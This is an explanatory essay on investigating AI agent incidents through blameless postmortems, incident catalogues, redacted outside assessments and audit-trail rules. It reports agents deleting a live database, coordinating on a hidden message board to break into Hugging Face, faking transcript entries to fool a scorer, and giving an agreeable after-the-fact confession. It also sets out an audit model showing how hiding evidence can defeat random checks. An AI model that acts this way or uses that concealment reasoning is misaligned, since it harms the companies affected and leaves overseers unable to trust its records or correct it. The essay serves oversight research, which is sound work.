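Correcting the shared memory stops other agents from relying on the false note about Joan Meyer, but it doesn't prevent the next bad merge. For that, the company's staff need to find out why the agent mistook two women for the same person, and someone has to record the answer. Many engineering teams would use a blameless postmortem, but that practice was developed for human mistakes. An agent has no job to lose, so it isn't obvious what a promise not to punish it would achieve.

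### From hospitals and cockpits to software

Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in its 2016 book on keeping large computer systems running, traces blameless reviews to healthcare and avionics. Many software engineers learned about them from John Allspaw, an executive at the online marketplace Etsy. He described Etsy's approach on the company's engineering blog in 2012 and reposted the article on his own site, Kitchen Soap (2013).

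Allspaw argues that when a company punishes or shames an engineer who contributed to a failure, her colleagues trust their managers less and leave awkward details out of their accounts. The managers then lose touch with how people really do the work, so hidden hazards stay in place and the next failure becomes more likely. Without the threat of punishment, people should be more willing to tell the whole story.

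According to Quartz's *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, Etsy engineers who made a mistake could describe what they did, the effects they saw, what they expected and what they thought had happened. Some employees emailed their colleagues about a mistake so that nobody else would make it.

Finished postmortems follow a fairly standard format. A Google engineer's slides for the SRE MUC Meetup (2023) list a record of the incident, including the responders' actions and the effect on users, followed by the causes and triggers, and steps to prevent a repeat. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* adds that the participants build the timeline together. Google also advises teams to decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Such events include a monitoring failure, which usually means a person had to discover the problem. The Meyer merge would qualify,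 because no alarm went off during the hour before the engineer found it.

Google's reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had. The assumption may be false in a particular case, but it is useful because it makes the reviewer ask what the engineer could see on her screen. The answer usually leads to something the company can fix, while concluding that she was careless seldom does.

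### The evidence that people report more

Google's later chapter, also titled *Postmortem Culture*, claims that blameless reviews lead to more reliable systems. Google bases this on its own experience, which is some evidence, but a company that adopts blameless reviews may well improve its testing and monitoring in the same years, which could also make its systems more reliable.

Aviation offers better evidence. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly survived the same misunderstanding weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names from the reports, and the regulator normally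 waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

In 2001, a new Danish law protected people in aviation from punishment and publicity if they reported their mistakes. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and in the first year under the new rules they filed more than 900. The law also made it an offence not to report, so the protection can't explain the whole increase. The count also doesn't show how candid the reports were or whether flying became safer.

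### Who has something to lose?

Pilots report more when they have a credible promise that they will keep their licences. Such a promise doesn't matter to an AI agent, but it still matters to the engineer who chose the agent's permissions, whoever wrote its instructions, and any manager who approved the setup. These people will supply much of the postmortem, and they can leave out the awkward parts as easily as a pilot can.

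Punishment during training can also distort an agent's records, whether or not the agent feels fear. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about how to cheat on a task. Strong penalties of this kind can lead models to hide the bad behaviour. A developer who trains a model until its reasoning contains no admissions may therefore get cleaner transcripts from an agent that behaves no better.

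The assumption of good intentions does not carry over well to AI agents. If reviewers assumed that the agent had done the right thing with the information it had, they might never look for a fault in its training. They can, however, check what information it had, because a complete transcript contains the text the model received. An engineer has to remember what was on her screen at the time.

A blameless postmortem can look for causes in the surrounding system almost exactly as it would after a human error. Ulveon (2026), a site reliability engineer, argues in *Why did AI destroy my production database?* that companies should plan for a careless agent as they would for a careless or malicious employee. On this view, an agent destroys a database because its owner gave it a password, a route to the live data and no adequate limit on the damage. Ulveon would ask how a single user could bring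 down the system and how to prevent that whole class of failure.

This is good advice about deletions, but Ulveon also calls the cause of an outage unimportant, which would be a mistake in the Meyer case. The company wanted the agent to merge records, so it had to allow merges. Tighter permissions might have limited the damage to 5 pairs instead of 20, but they would not have helped the agent tell one Joan Meyer from another. To fix that, the engineer has to find out what went wrong in the merges the agent was allowed to make.

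### Tracing an agent's error to its cause

Ezell and colleagues published a framework for this in 2025. They borrowed from accident investigation, including an aviation method that traces a crash from the pilot's unsafe act back to the organisation's practices. Their framework divides the causes of an agent's error into three groups.

*System factors* are built into the agent before it gets a task. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions, and the *scaffolding*, which is the code that passes text between the model, its user and its tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to a task, such as an ambiguous request, a faulty tool or a web page with false information. *Cognitive errors* are the failures closest to the harm, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out its choice incorrectly.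 Ezell and colleagues use the term for flaws visible in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, so a postmortem that stops at "the agent misunderstood" leaves out what led to the misunderstanding. In the Meyers' case, it could have had any of several causes.

| Possible cause | Type of factor | Record that would reveal it | Likely fix |
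|---|---|---|---|
| The user asked the agent to merge everyone with the same name | Contextual (task) | The user's instructions | Write a better instruction |
| The search tool returned names without addresses | Contextual (tool) | The tool's output | Repair the tool |
| The scaffolding cut the addresses before the model received them | System | The scaffolding's inputs and outputs | Repair the code |
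| The model received both addresses and merged the records anyway | Cognitive error, with a further cause to find | The model's full input, reasoning and actions | Block merges when addresses differ, then test the model |

Whether the search tool or the scaffolding was faulty, the model would receive the same list of names with no addresses. The engineer could tell which had failed only if the company had logged each component separately. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and the companies that deploy agents to store every component's inputs and outputs, with times and identifiers.

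They also want investigators to have documentation of the system and information about its tools. Companies should keep material that is too sensitive for the incident report, such as complete logs and a list of recent changes to the model or scaffolding, and provide it on request. For each tool, companies should be able to show how the agent got access, what it tried to do with the tool, and what state the tool was in before and after.

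For serious incidents, investigators may need to run the same version of the agent again under the same conditions. This makes agents easier to investigate than people in one respect, because investigators can't rerun an engineer's work with one detail changed. But the same model can respond differently to the same input, so one rerun without the error would not rule out the agent as the cause.

The framework's case study shows the limits of investigating an incident without such access. In 2025 researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for its user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Better labelling of outside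 text might solve one of these problems but not the other.

Their framework is a proposal, and they do not test whether it helps investigators find the right cause more often. It does show one weakness of the usual postmortem, which is that reviewers normally ask whoever made the error why it happened.

### The confession at PocketOS

After an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, the company's founder, Crane, asked it about the deletion. It replied with a confession, which PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes at length. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". PC Gamer concluded that the agent knew it was breaking its guidelines and went ahead anyway.

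The confession doesn't establish that. The agent wrote it after the deletion, in reply to a question from Crane, whose data it had deleted. By then it had evidence of the outcome, and a language model can turn such evidence into a convincing story about a guess, whether or not anything like a guess came before the command. Ezell and colleagues also note that users' feedback can train models to give agreeable answers instead of correct ones, and a full admission of guilt was probably the most agreeable answer to give Crane.

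Investigators can still use the confession as a list of things to check.

| What the agent wrote | Where an investigator could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane's instructions, and the commands in the transcript |
| It had not read Railway's documentation | The pages and files it opened during the run |
| It had not checked whether the test and live environments shared the volume | The requests it sent to Railway before the deletion |
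| It had broken every principle it was given | The safety rules in the project's settings, compared with its actions |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Any reasoning recorded before the deletion |

Most of these claims are about actions, so investigators should be able to check them against the logs. But the guess is about what led to the command. Reasoning recorded beforehand would be better evidence of that than an explanation written afterwards, but neither would be conclusive.

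The confession also draws attention away from causes that people could fix. It reads as though the agent's poor character were the problem, and PC Gamer took its headline from it. Crane's complaints about the companies involved would be more useful in a postmortem. The access token the agent found could delete data anywhere in PocketOS's Railway account, and Railway stored the ordinary backups with the data they were meant to protect. Crane also admitted that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a key to its live systems on its computer. An investigator could check all of this without questioning the agent.

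### A deleted line at Amazon

At PocketOS, the agent got all the blame. In March 2026, Amazon was accused of doing the opposite by removing mentions of AI from an account of what had gone wrong.

NDTV, summarising internal documents cited by Business Insider, reported that Amazon's shopping site showed customers wrong delivery times on 2 March and lost 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was part of the cause. On 5 March the site lost 6.3 million orders in an outage after someone released a change without the formal approval process. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reported that customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts.

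Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, put the outages on the agenda of a regular weekly meeting on 10 March. According to the Financial Times, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" that had affected many customers or systems and involved "Gen-AI assisted changes". Tom's Hardware, citing the newspaper, reports that the note listed the use of generative AI tools without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor.

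*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that a document prepared for the meeting originally named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Roytburg attributes this to the Financial Times, which she says viewed both versions. The HR Digest's *In the Faltering Era of AI, Amazon Conducts a “Deep Dive”* instead credits CNBC with reporting the deletion.

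Amazon replied in a blog post on 11 March that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved AI-written code. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its first claims. The post does not mention the deleted line.

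Much of what both sides reported could be true. An engineer who changes a system on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change, even if he typed the whole change himself. The two accounts also cover different periods, since Amazon's count refers to outages in a single week, while the deleted line reportedly described a pattern over more than five months.

The two versions that the Financial Times reportedly saw would show that somebody changed the document, but not why. A colleague may have pointed out that the line was inaccurate, in which case removing it was ordinary editing, or somebody may have wanted to spare the company's AI programme embarrassment. A comment beside the deletion, like those Wikipedia asks for when editors remove AI-written text, would have helped the people at the meeting judge the change. Without one, they may not have known there was anything to discuss.

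Amazon published its conclusions about the incidents, but no timeline or logs that would let an outsider check them. Its post says the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" and blames a user error that Amazon's systems let spread too far. That is hard to reconcile with the inaccurate advice the post describes a few lines later. A blameless postmortem would cover the stale wiki page, the tool that relied on it, the engineer who trusted the tool, and the systems that failed to contain the result. Amazon singled out the engineer, the only one of these contributors who could be embarrassed, by calling everything except the containment failure a user error. It did acknowledge that failure and says it has updated its guidance.

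Quinn (2026), a consultant who writes about Amazon's cloud business, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon has a habit of blaming its engineers when its AI products are involved, although he thinks it usually owns up to its failures very well. He describes an outage in December 2025 in which Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, tore down and replaced part of a live system, disabling a service that customers use to track their costs. Amazon attributed that interruption to "user error" too, specifically misconfigured access controls, and introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

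He is judging public statements, which companies write for newspapers and customers. Amazon's internal reviews, which it calls Corrections of Error, may treat the engineers more fairly. But engineers who read "user error" in their employer's public statement have some reason to be careful about what they write in the next internal review.

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. The documents that NDTV describes set out a 90-day programme under which two people must review changes to about 335 critical systems. If the programme covers all changes to those systems, with or without AI, it is consistent with Amazon's denial.

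### When nobody is to blame

Suppose the company in the Meyer case writes in its postmortem, "The agent misidentified some duplicates, and we have improved its instructions." This is blameless but nearly useless, because it omits who allowed an agent to merge records in bulk and whether anybody had tested it on customers who share a name.

A blameless review protects a junior employee who makes an error from being punished for decisions made above her. If an agent made the error, there may be no junior employee to protect, and the promise of blamelessness then benefits the managers who deployed the agent and the company that sold it. This is the most serious objection to using the word "blameless" for agents.

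Allspaw intended blamelessness to keep people accountable. In a passage quoted in *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism*, he describes a "just culture" as an effort to balance safety and accountability. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls the approach "forward-looking accountability". People give a full account of what happened and help prevent a repeat, and in return they do not face punishment for an honest mistake.

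A postmortem can meet that standard and still be specific. The company could name the model and its version, and record that the data team had approved bulk merges the previous Monday after a test in which no two customers shared a name. In a small firm, everyone will know who ran the test. That is acceptable, because the promise not to punish her doesn't require leaving her decision out of the document.

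However, an employer can make this promise only to its own staff. The PocketOS case involved PocketOS, Railway and the makers of Cursor and Claude, and none of them could protect the others from a lawsuit or a lost customer. When a critic accused Crane of blaming everyone except his own company, Crane compared himself to a driver who had paid for airbags that did not exist. He may have had a point, but two companies arguing over who pays are unlikely to volunteer their most damaging logs. The companies still have the fear that Allspaw wanted to remove from engineers, and Ezell and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents fully.

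In NASA's system, the regulator deals with this by agreeing in advance to waive some penalties, and a different body is in charge of the reports. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure system for comprehensive reports about AI incidents in 2025. If someone builds one, aviation's exclusions are worth copying along with its protections. A pilot who reports a near miss can keep her licence, but her report does not determine what an airline owes to the victims of a crash. Similarly, the company can promise its engineer that she won't be punished for the Meyer merge, but it can't use that promise to turn away the customer in Leeds.

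## What can overseers no longer find out when records are missing?

A postmortem of the Meyer merge can explain one error and perhaps help prevent the next. It can't show how often the company's agent makes such errors, whether another agent would make fewer, or whether the same thing keeps happening elsewhere. To judge this, overseers such as managers, auditors and regulators need to compare the records of many incidents. Someone who deleted one of those records may have had a good reason, but was probably thinking only about that record.

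### How removal hides a pattern

Suppose the company's reviewers investigate a type of error once they have seen three similar cases, and the agent makes that error five times in a year. If each case has a 90% chance of still being on record when the reviewers look, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least three. If each case has a 30% chance of still being on record, the reviewers' chance of finding at least three falls to about 16%.

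The chance that exactly *k* of the five cases survive is C(5,*k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(5 − *k*), where *p* is the chance that any one survives and C(5,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* cases out of five. With *p* at 0.3, this gives 13.2% for exactly three cases, 2.8% for four and 0.2% for all five, which add up to the 16%. At that rate of loss, the agent would have to make the error nine times for the reviewers to have a better than even chance of noticing, and 25 times for a 99% chance.

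Reviewers who know how much is missing can compensate by investigating after fewer cases. If 30% of records survive, investigating after one case instead of three raises their chance of catching a problem to 83%, but also causes more false alarms. They can't set a sensible threshold if nobody recorded the deletions.

The formula also assumes that each record survives or disappears independently, but one command often removes many, as restoring the 9:55 backup did. If a single purge has a 70% chance of destroying all five cases, reviewers see the pattern 30% of the time, compared with 16% when records are deleted separately. However, they are left without even one odd case that might prompt them to look further 70% of the time, compared with 17% for separate deletions.

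### How the worse agent can look better

Suppose the company tests two agents on 1,000 tasks each. Agent A's errors are mostly wrong phone numbers, which staff revert. Agent B tends to merge different customers' records, as in the Meyer case, and the privacy officer purges most of those versions because they expose people's addresses.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 30 | 50 |
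| Share still on record | 90% | 30% |
| Errors on record | 27 | 15 |

B makes two-thirds more errors than A, and its errors are worse, but a manager who relies on the record will conclude that B makes about half as many. Nobody tried to deceive her, and the privacy officer may have been right to purge every one of those versions.

If the company had lost the records of 70% of each agent's errors, 9 would remain for A and 15 for B. The order would still be right, although counts that small could easily mislead by chance. In this example, deleting records unevenly distorts the comparison more than deleting many of them evenly. If removal notices named the agent and the type of error, the manager could recover the true counts of 30 and 50 without seeing anybody's address.

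### Estimating the incidents that nobody listed

Overseers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, returning it and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works with two lists of incidents.

Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 30, and 12 appear on both, so together they contain 58 different incidents. The first list includes 12 of the 30 incidents on the second, or 40%. If it also includes 40% of all incidents, the total is about 100 (40 × 30 ÷ 12), and about 42 are on neither list. The estimate is rough because so few incidents appear on both lists, and a standard approximation gives a range of about 65 to 130 for the total.

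This works only if both lists cover the same kind of incident over the same period, and if someone can tell when two entries describe the same event. Being on one list must not make an incident more or less likely to be on the other. On at least one list, every incident must also have had the same chance of being included.

The last two assumptions are doubtful for AI incidents. People who compile lists read the same news, so they tend to include the same famous incidents and miss the same obscure ones. This increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If the lists shared 20 entries instead of 12, the estimate would fall to 60. If compilers skip incidents already listed elsewhere, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. An overlap of 6 would give 200.

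The method can estimate how many incidents the compilers overlooked, but not how many somebody erased from the records before either compiler looked. An incident with no surviving trace had no chance of being on either list, so the estimate of 100 leaves it out too.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, keeps a public catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously.

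Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, and 3 come from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic probably has the most cases because it described more incidents in enough detail for METR to use. Counting the cases by company would suggest that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, and that Google's and Meta's never do. This is the same distortion as with the two agents in the example, but here it comes from uneven publication and makes the company that discloses most look worst.

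The total doesn't measure how often incidents happen either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the incidents it considered most interesting. It also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

None of the agents in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence in their logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. But an agent that did erase its traces would be much less likely to end up in a catalogue, so overseers can't tell from these cases how rare such agents are.

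*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists real-world cases of scheming found in public sources. It defines scheming as AI systems covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from them. Putting this list and METR's into the formula above would produce a meaningless total, because 18 of METR's cases came from its own tests, not real-world use, and so could not have appeared on the other list.

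### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

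Early reports said the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeated this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reached a different conclusion from the agents' messages and reasoning. Many agents were given an impossible task and had already worked out how to produce the answer by cheating. They expected the automatic scorer to reject that answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Locking up the solutions would therefore not have removed their main reason for the attack.

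On 28 July, METR had set out what such an investigation needs in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's summary, outside researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. They should find out whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances and which training produced the behaviour. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

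The real investigation began the next day and was much smaller. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. OpenAI gave them about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' full written reasoning.

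Wijk and colleagues at first had only about 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of intrusion. Such a search would tend to miss any agent that read the messages and stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whatever they did there. With these, the investigators could report that over 90% of the 533 agents active at one stage of the attack had joined it. They also discovered only on the third visit that they had made a basic mistake about a word in the messages. They had taken it for a phase of a project, when it was usually the name of an agent that organised much of the work.

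### What was missing from the transcripts

Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was resets of the *containers*, the isolated computing environments where the agents worked. Some transcripts also ended too early, and the investigators don't know how many.

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. OpenAI said reconstructing these wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them. The order of actions matters because an agent that attacked after reading another agent's request did something different from one that had already begun attacking. The investigators also couldn't establish what made a large share of the agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stop at once at about 1:30 on the morning of 12 July. They suspect that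 some outside process shut them down.

To estimate how much of the record they lacked, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that these transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity. The second figure is lower because an agent's transcript can be missing the part where it posted a message.

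This check resembles the two-list method, with the message board as one list and the transcripts as the other. It offers some protection against a company that withholds records. If OpenAI had held back many agents' transcripts, those agents' messages would have had no traceable author. The protection is limited because OpenAI supplied both sets of records. The check also misses actions that left no message on the board and messages that agents sent through other channels, which Wijk and colleagues believe carried a small minority of the traffic.

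With a tenth of the activity missing from the transcripts, overseers can still tell that hundreds of agents took part, but they could miss a rare event. If one agent did something much worse than the others on a single occasion, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the transcripts don't show it, and a higher chance if the agent tried to hide it.

Agents have also altered records they could reach. Investigators found false entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. All of these entries were small, obvious tests, and in the reasoning the investigators read, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The 7% is a minimum because more careful false entries would be harder to spot.

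### What the investigators could not test or ask

About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators therefore could not rerun the agents with one detail changed, such as by giving them tasks they could solve, although locking up a model that had just helped break into another company is easy to defend. External testers who see only finished models would never have tested this one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders need access like an employee's during development.

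The agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the incident. It did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. OpenAI had said in a conference talk that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the break-in at its own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope. An investigation limited to one incident can't find a pattern that takes three similar incidents to notice, however good its records are.

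The available records were too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that models process. The investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. Sol also powered the other 5% of the agents under investigation, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

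Anthropic had a similar problem when it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it announced that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. If Anthropic had kept its test transcripts for only 30 days, its default for customers' data in 2025, the record of the January incident would have been gone long before August.

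Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known cases is a useful but weak test of the search, because a search that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about a quarter of the time.

### Findings that readers cannot see

An outside assessor may see a record but be unable to publish its contents. METR's terms with AI companies varied considerably during 2026.

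| Assessment | What the company could do | What readers learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February–March | Redact or anonymise its non-public information, or withdraw silently | Only about redactions that METR considers highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Redact any non-public information | Whether it removed anything important that the text doesn't mention |
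| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Redact any part, or veto publication | That it made no redactions |
| Assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic, November | Redact any non-public information | That it made redactions, and whether the findings depend on them |

Companies could leave the pilot without public notice, so although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers four companies, an outsider can't tell whether a fifth joined and left. The redaction statements in the later reports are more like Wikipedia's placeholders for hidden edits, which show that something was removed.

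For their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the unpublished examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who had only the public version were likely to overestimate the monitoring, and would not have known it without hearing from someone who had read both versions.

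Redaction was much heavier in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is important, and outsiders have to take much of the evidence for it on trust.

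### Why companies redact, and what critics reply

Anthropic said its redactions in November were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." OpenAI gave a similar reason for limiting quotation of its models' reasoning in the Hugging Face incident. The private report quoted over 100 passages, but Wijk and colleagues could publish only thirty word for word, and paraphrased others, because OpenAI considered the rest intellectual property. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

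These reasons have some merit. Competitors also read the reports, and a company that expects to lose its trade secrets will not invite anyone in. Assessors feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew their report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, although they stand by their conclusions. During the pilot, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

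Critics take such admissions as proof that the arrangement is too weak. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding assessors such as METR in AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. SE Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR's social ties to AI companies' employees would disqualify a financial auditor. A reader commented on the pilot report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Some critics want Congress to subpoena the records that OpenAI did not share.

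The company holds the power in these arrangements. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, and Anthropic decides what counts as confidential. The assessors still got results. OpenAI twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in its data, and Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was preparing records for METR. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems in October. The heavy redactions came the following month, so wider access for assessors did not let the public see more of the evidence.

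Someone who has read the hidden text can partly remedy this by judging whether the company should have hidden it. METR (2026) did this for Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reading the unredacted version and assessing the redactions against four criteria. Readers still can't see the evidence, but they no longer have only the company's word that the redactions were reasonable.

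### Why more audits may not deter

An overseer with incomplete records might try to compensate by inspecting more often. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, the economists Gans and Holden (2026) use a mathematical model to examine when that works and apply the model to the Hugging Face incident.

In the standard economic theory of enforcement, people break a rule if they gain more from doing so than they expect to lose in punishment, so inspections can be rare if the punishment is severe enough. An AI agent's punishment is a penalty in its training objective, which the provider can make as large as it likes. But the provider can only penalise what it finds out about, and the agent may be able to change the evidence.

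In Gans and Holden's model, the agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action and, if it takes the unauthorised one, how much to conceal. The provider commits in advance to random audits and a penalty. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the agent gains 10 points from the unauthorised action and loses 10 if caught. If it leaves the evidence alone, any audit will catch it. Hiding the evidence takes effort worth 2 points and reduces the chance that an audit catches it to one in ten.

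| Share of runs audited | Expected score if it leaves the evidence | Expected score if it hides the evidence | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 7.9 | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 7 | 10% |

The agent does better by leaving the evidence alone at the lowest audit rate and by hiding it at the higher rates. Auditing five times as many runs therefore halves the share of violations caught, and auditing every run only brings it back to 10%. The agent breaks the rule in all three cases because it gains more than it loses each time. An overseer who saw the number of detected violations fall between the first and second rows might conclude that the agent had improved.

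A larger penalty would solve the problem in this example. With a penalty of 100 points, the agent loses on average by breaking the rule if the provider audits more than 80% of runs. With a penalty of 1,000 points, that threshold falls to 8%. But this works only because some evidence survives. If the agent could give up its 2 points to destroy all the evidence, it would gain 8 points whatever the penalty and however often the provider audited.

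Gans and Holden show that if an agent gains more by breaking a rule than it gives up to erase the evidence, no audit rate or penalty will deter every type of agent. The provider then has to preserve better evidence, make concealment harder or block ways of doing it, or reduce what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

Rare audits also fail if the agent can find out in advance which runs the provider will check. It can then break the rule only on the runs that won't be checked. When finding out takes effort, the provider must still audit at some minimum rate, which a larger penalty cannot lower. Rare audits with severe penalties, which look the least expensive, are the most vulnerable to this.

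The model assumes that the agent understands the audit rules and correctly judges its chances. The agents in the Hugging Face incident did not, since they worked hard to defeat a transcript check that OpenAI's scorer never made. The incident still fits part of the model, because the prospect of oversight changed what the agents did, though much of the change was attempted concealment.

Gans and Holden conclude, however, that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. They blame the cheating on the size of the penalty and the timing of the check. The worst outcome the agents expected was disqualification, which would lose them only the credit for the task. On a task they could not solve honestly, they had no credit to lose, and stopping earned nothing, so cheating could never leave them worse off. OpenAI had also fixed its scoring method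 in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it. Giving credit for stopping when a task is impossible would have made cheating less attractive, even without extra audits.

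## How can a log be corrected without being rewritten?

Overseers need logs that nobody can quietly change, but mistakes in logs still have to be corrected. Bookkeepers solved this problem long before computers. If a clerk records a payment of £450 as £540, she leaves the figure in place, adds a *reversing entry* of −£540, then enters £450, and dates both new entries. The three lines add up to £450, so the customer's balance is right, and an auditor can still see the mistake and when the clerk corrected it.

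Doctors follow a similar rule. A doctor who records a dose incorrectly adds a signed and dated amendment. On paper, she crosses out the error with a single line, leaving it legible because a nurse may already have acted on the wrong dose.

With the bookkeeper's method, the balance already includes the correction, so readers don't have to notice a label, as they do with a retracted paper. Most later authors failed to acknowledge the labels on retracted papers. A shared record can work like the bookkeeper's ledger if software calculates the current version from the full list of entries. A Git revert has much the same effect.

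### What regulators and standards bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted this norm for electronic records in 1997. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, the official online text of the rule, requires companies to keep a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. They must keep the trail for at least as long as the record itself. Under the rule, "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." A separate FDA rule for laboratory studies, quoted in FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*, also requires a record of the reason for each change and the person responsible.

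If these rules applied to the customer database with the two Joan Meyers, the engineer could revert the merge and give a reason, but she could not overwrite the wrong values without leaving a trace. The EU's privacy regulators gave similar advice on blockchains, which are append-only by design. Their 2025 draft guidelines, as the National Law Review summarised them, advised correcting an old entry with a new transaction unless the correction required deletion.

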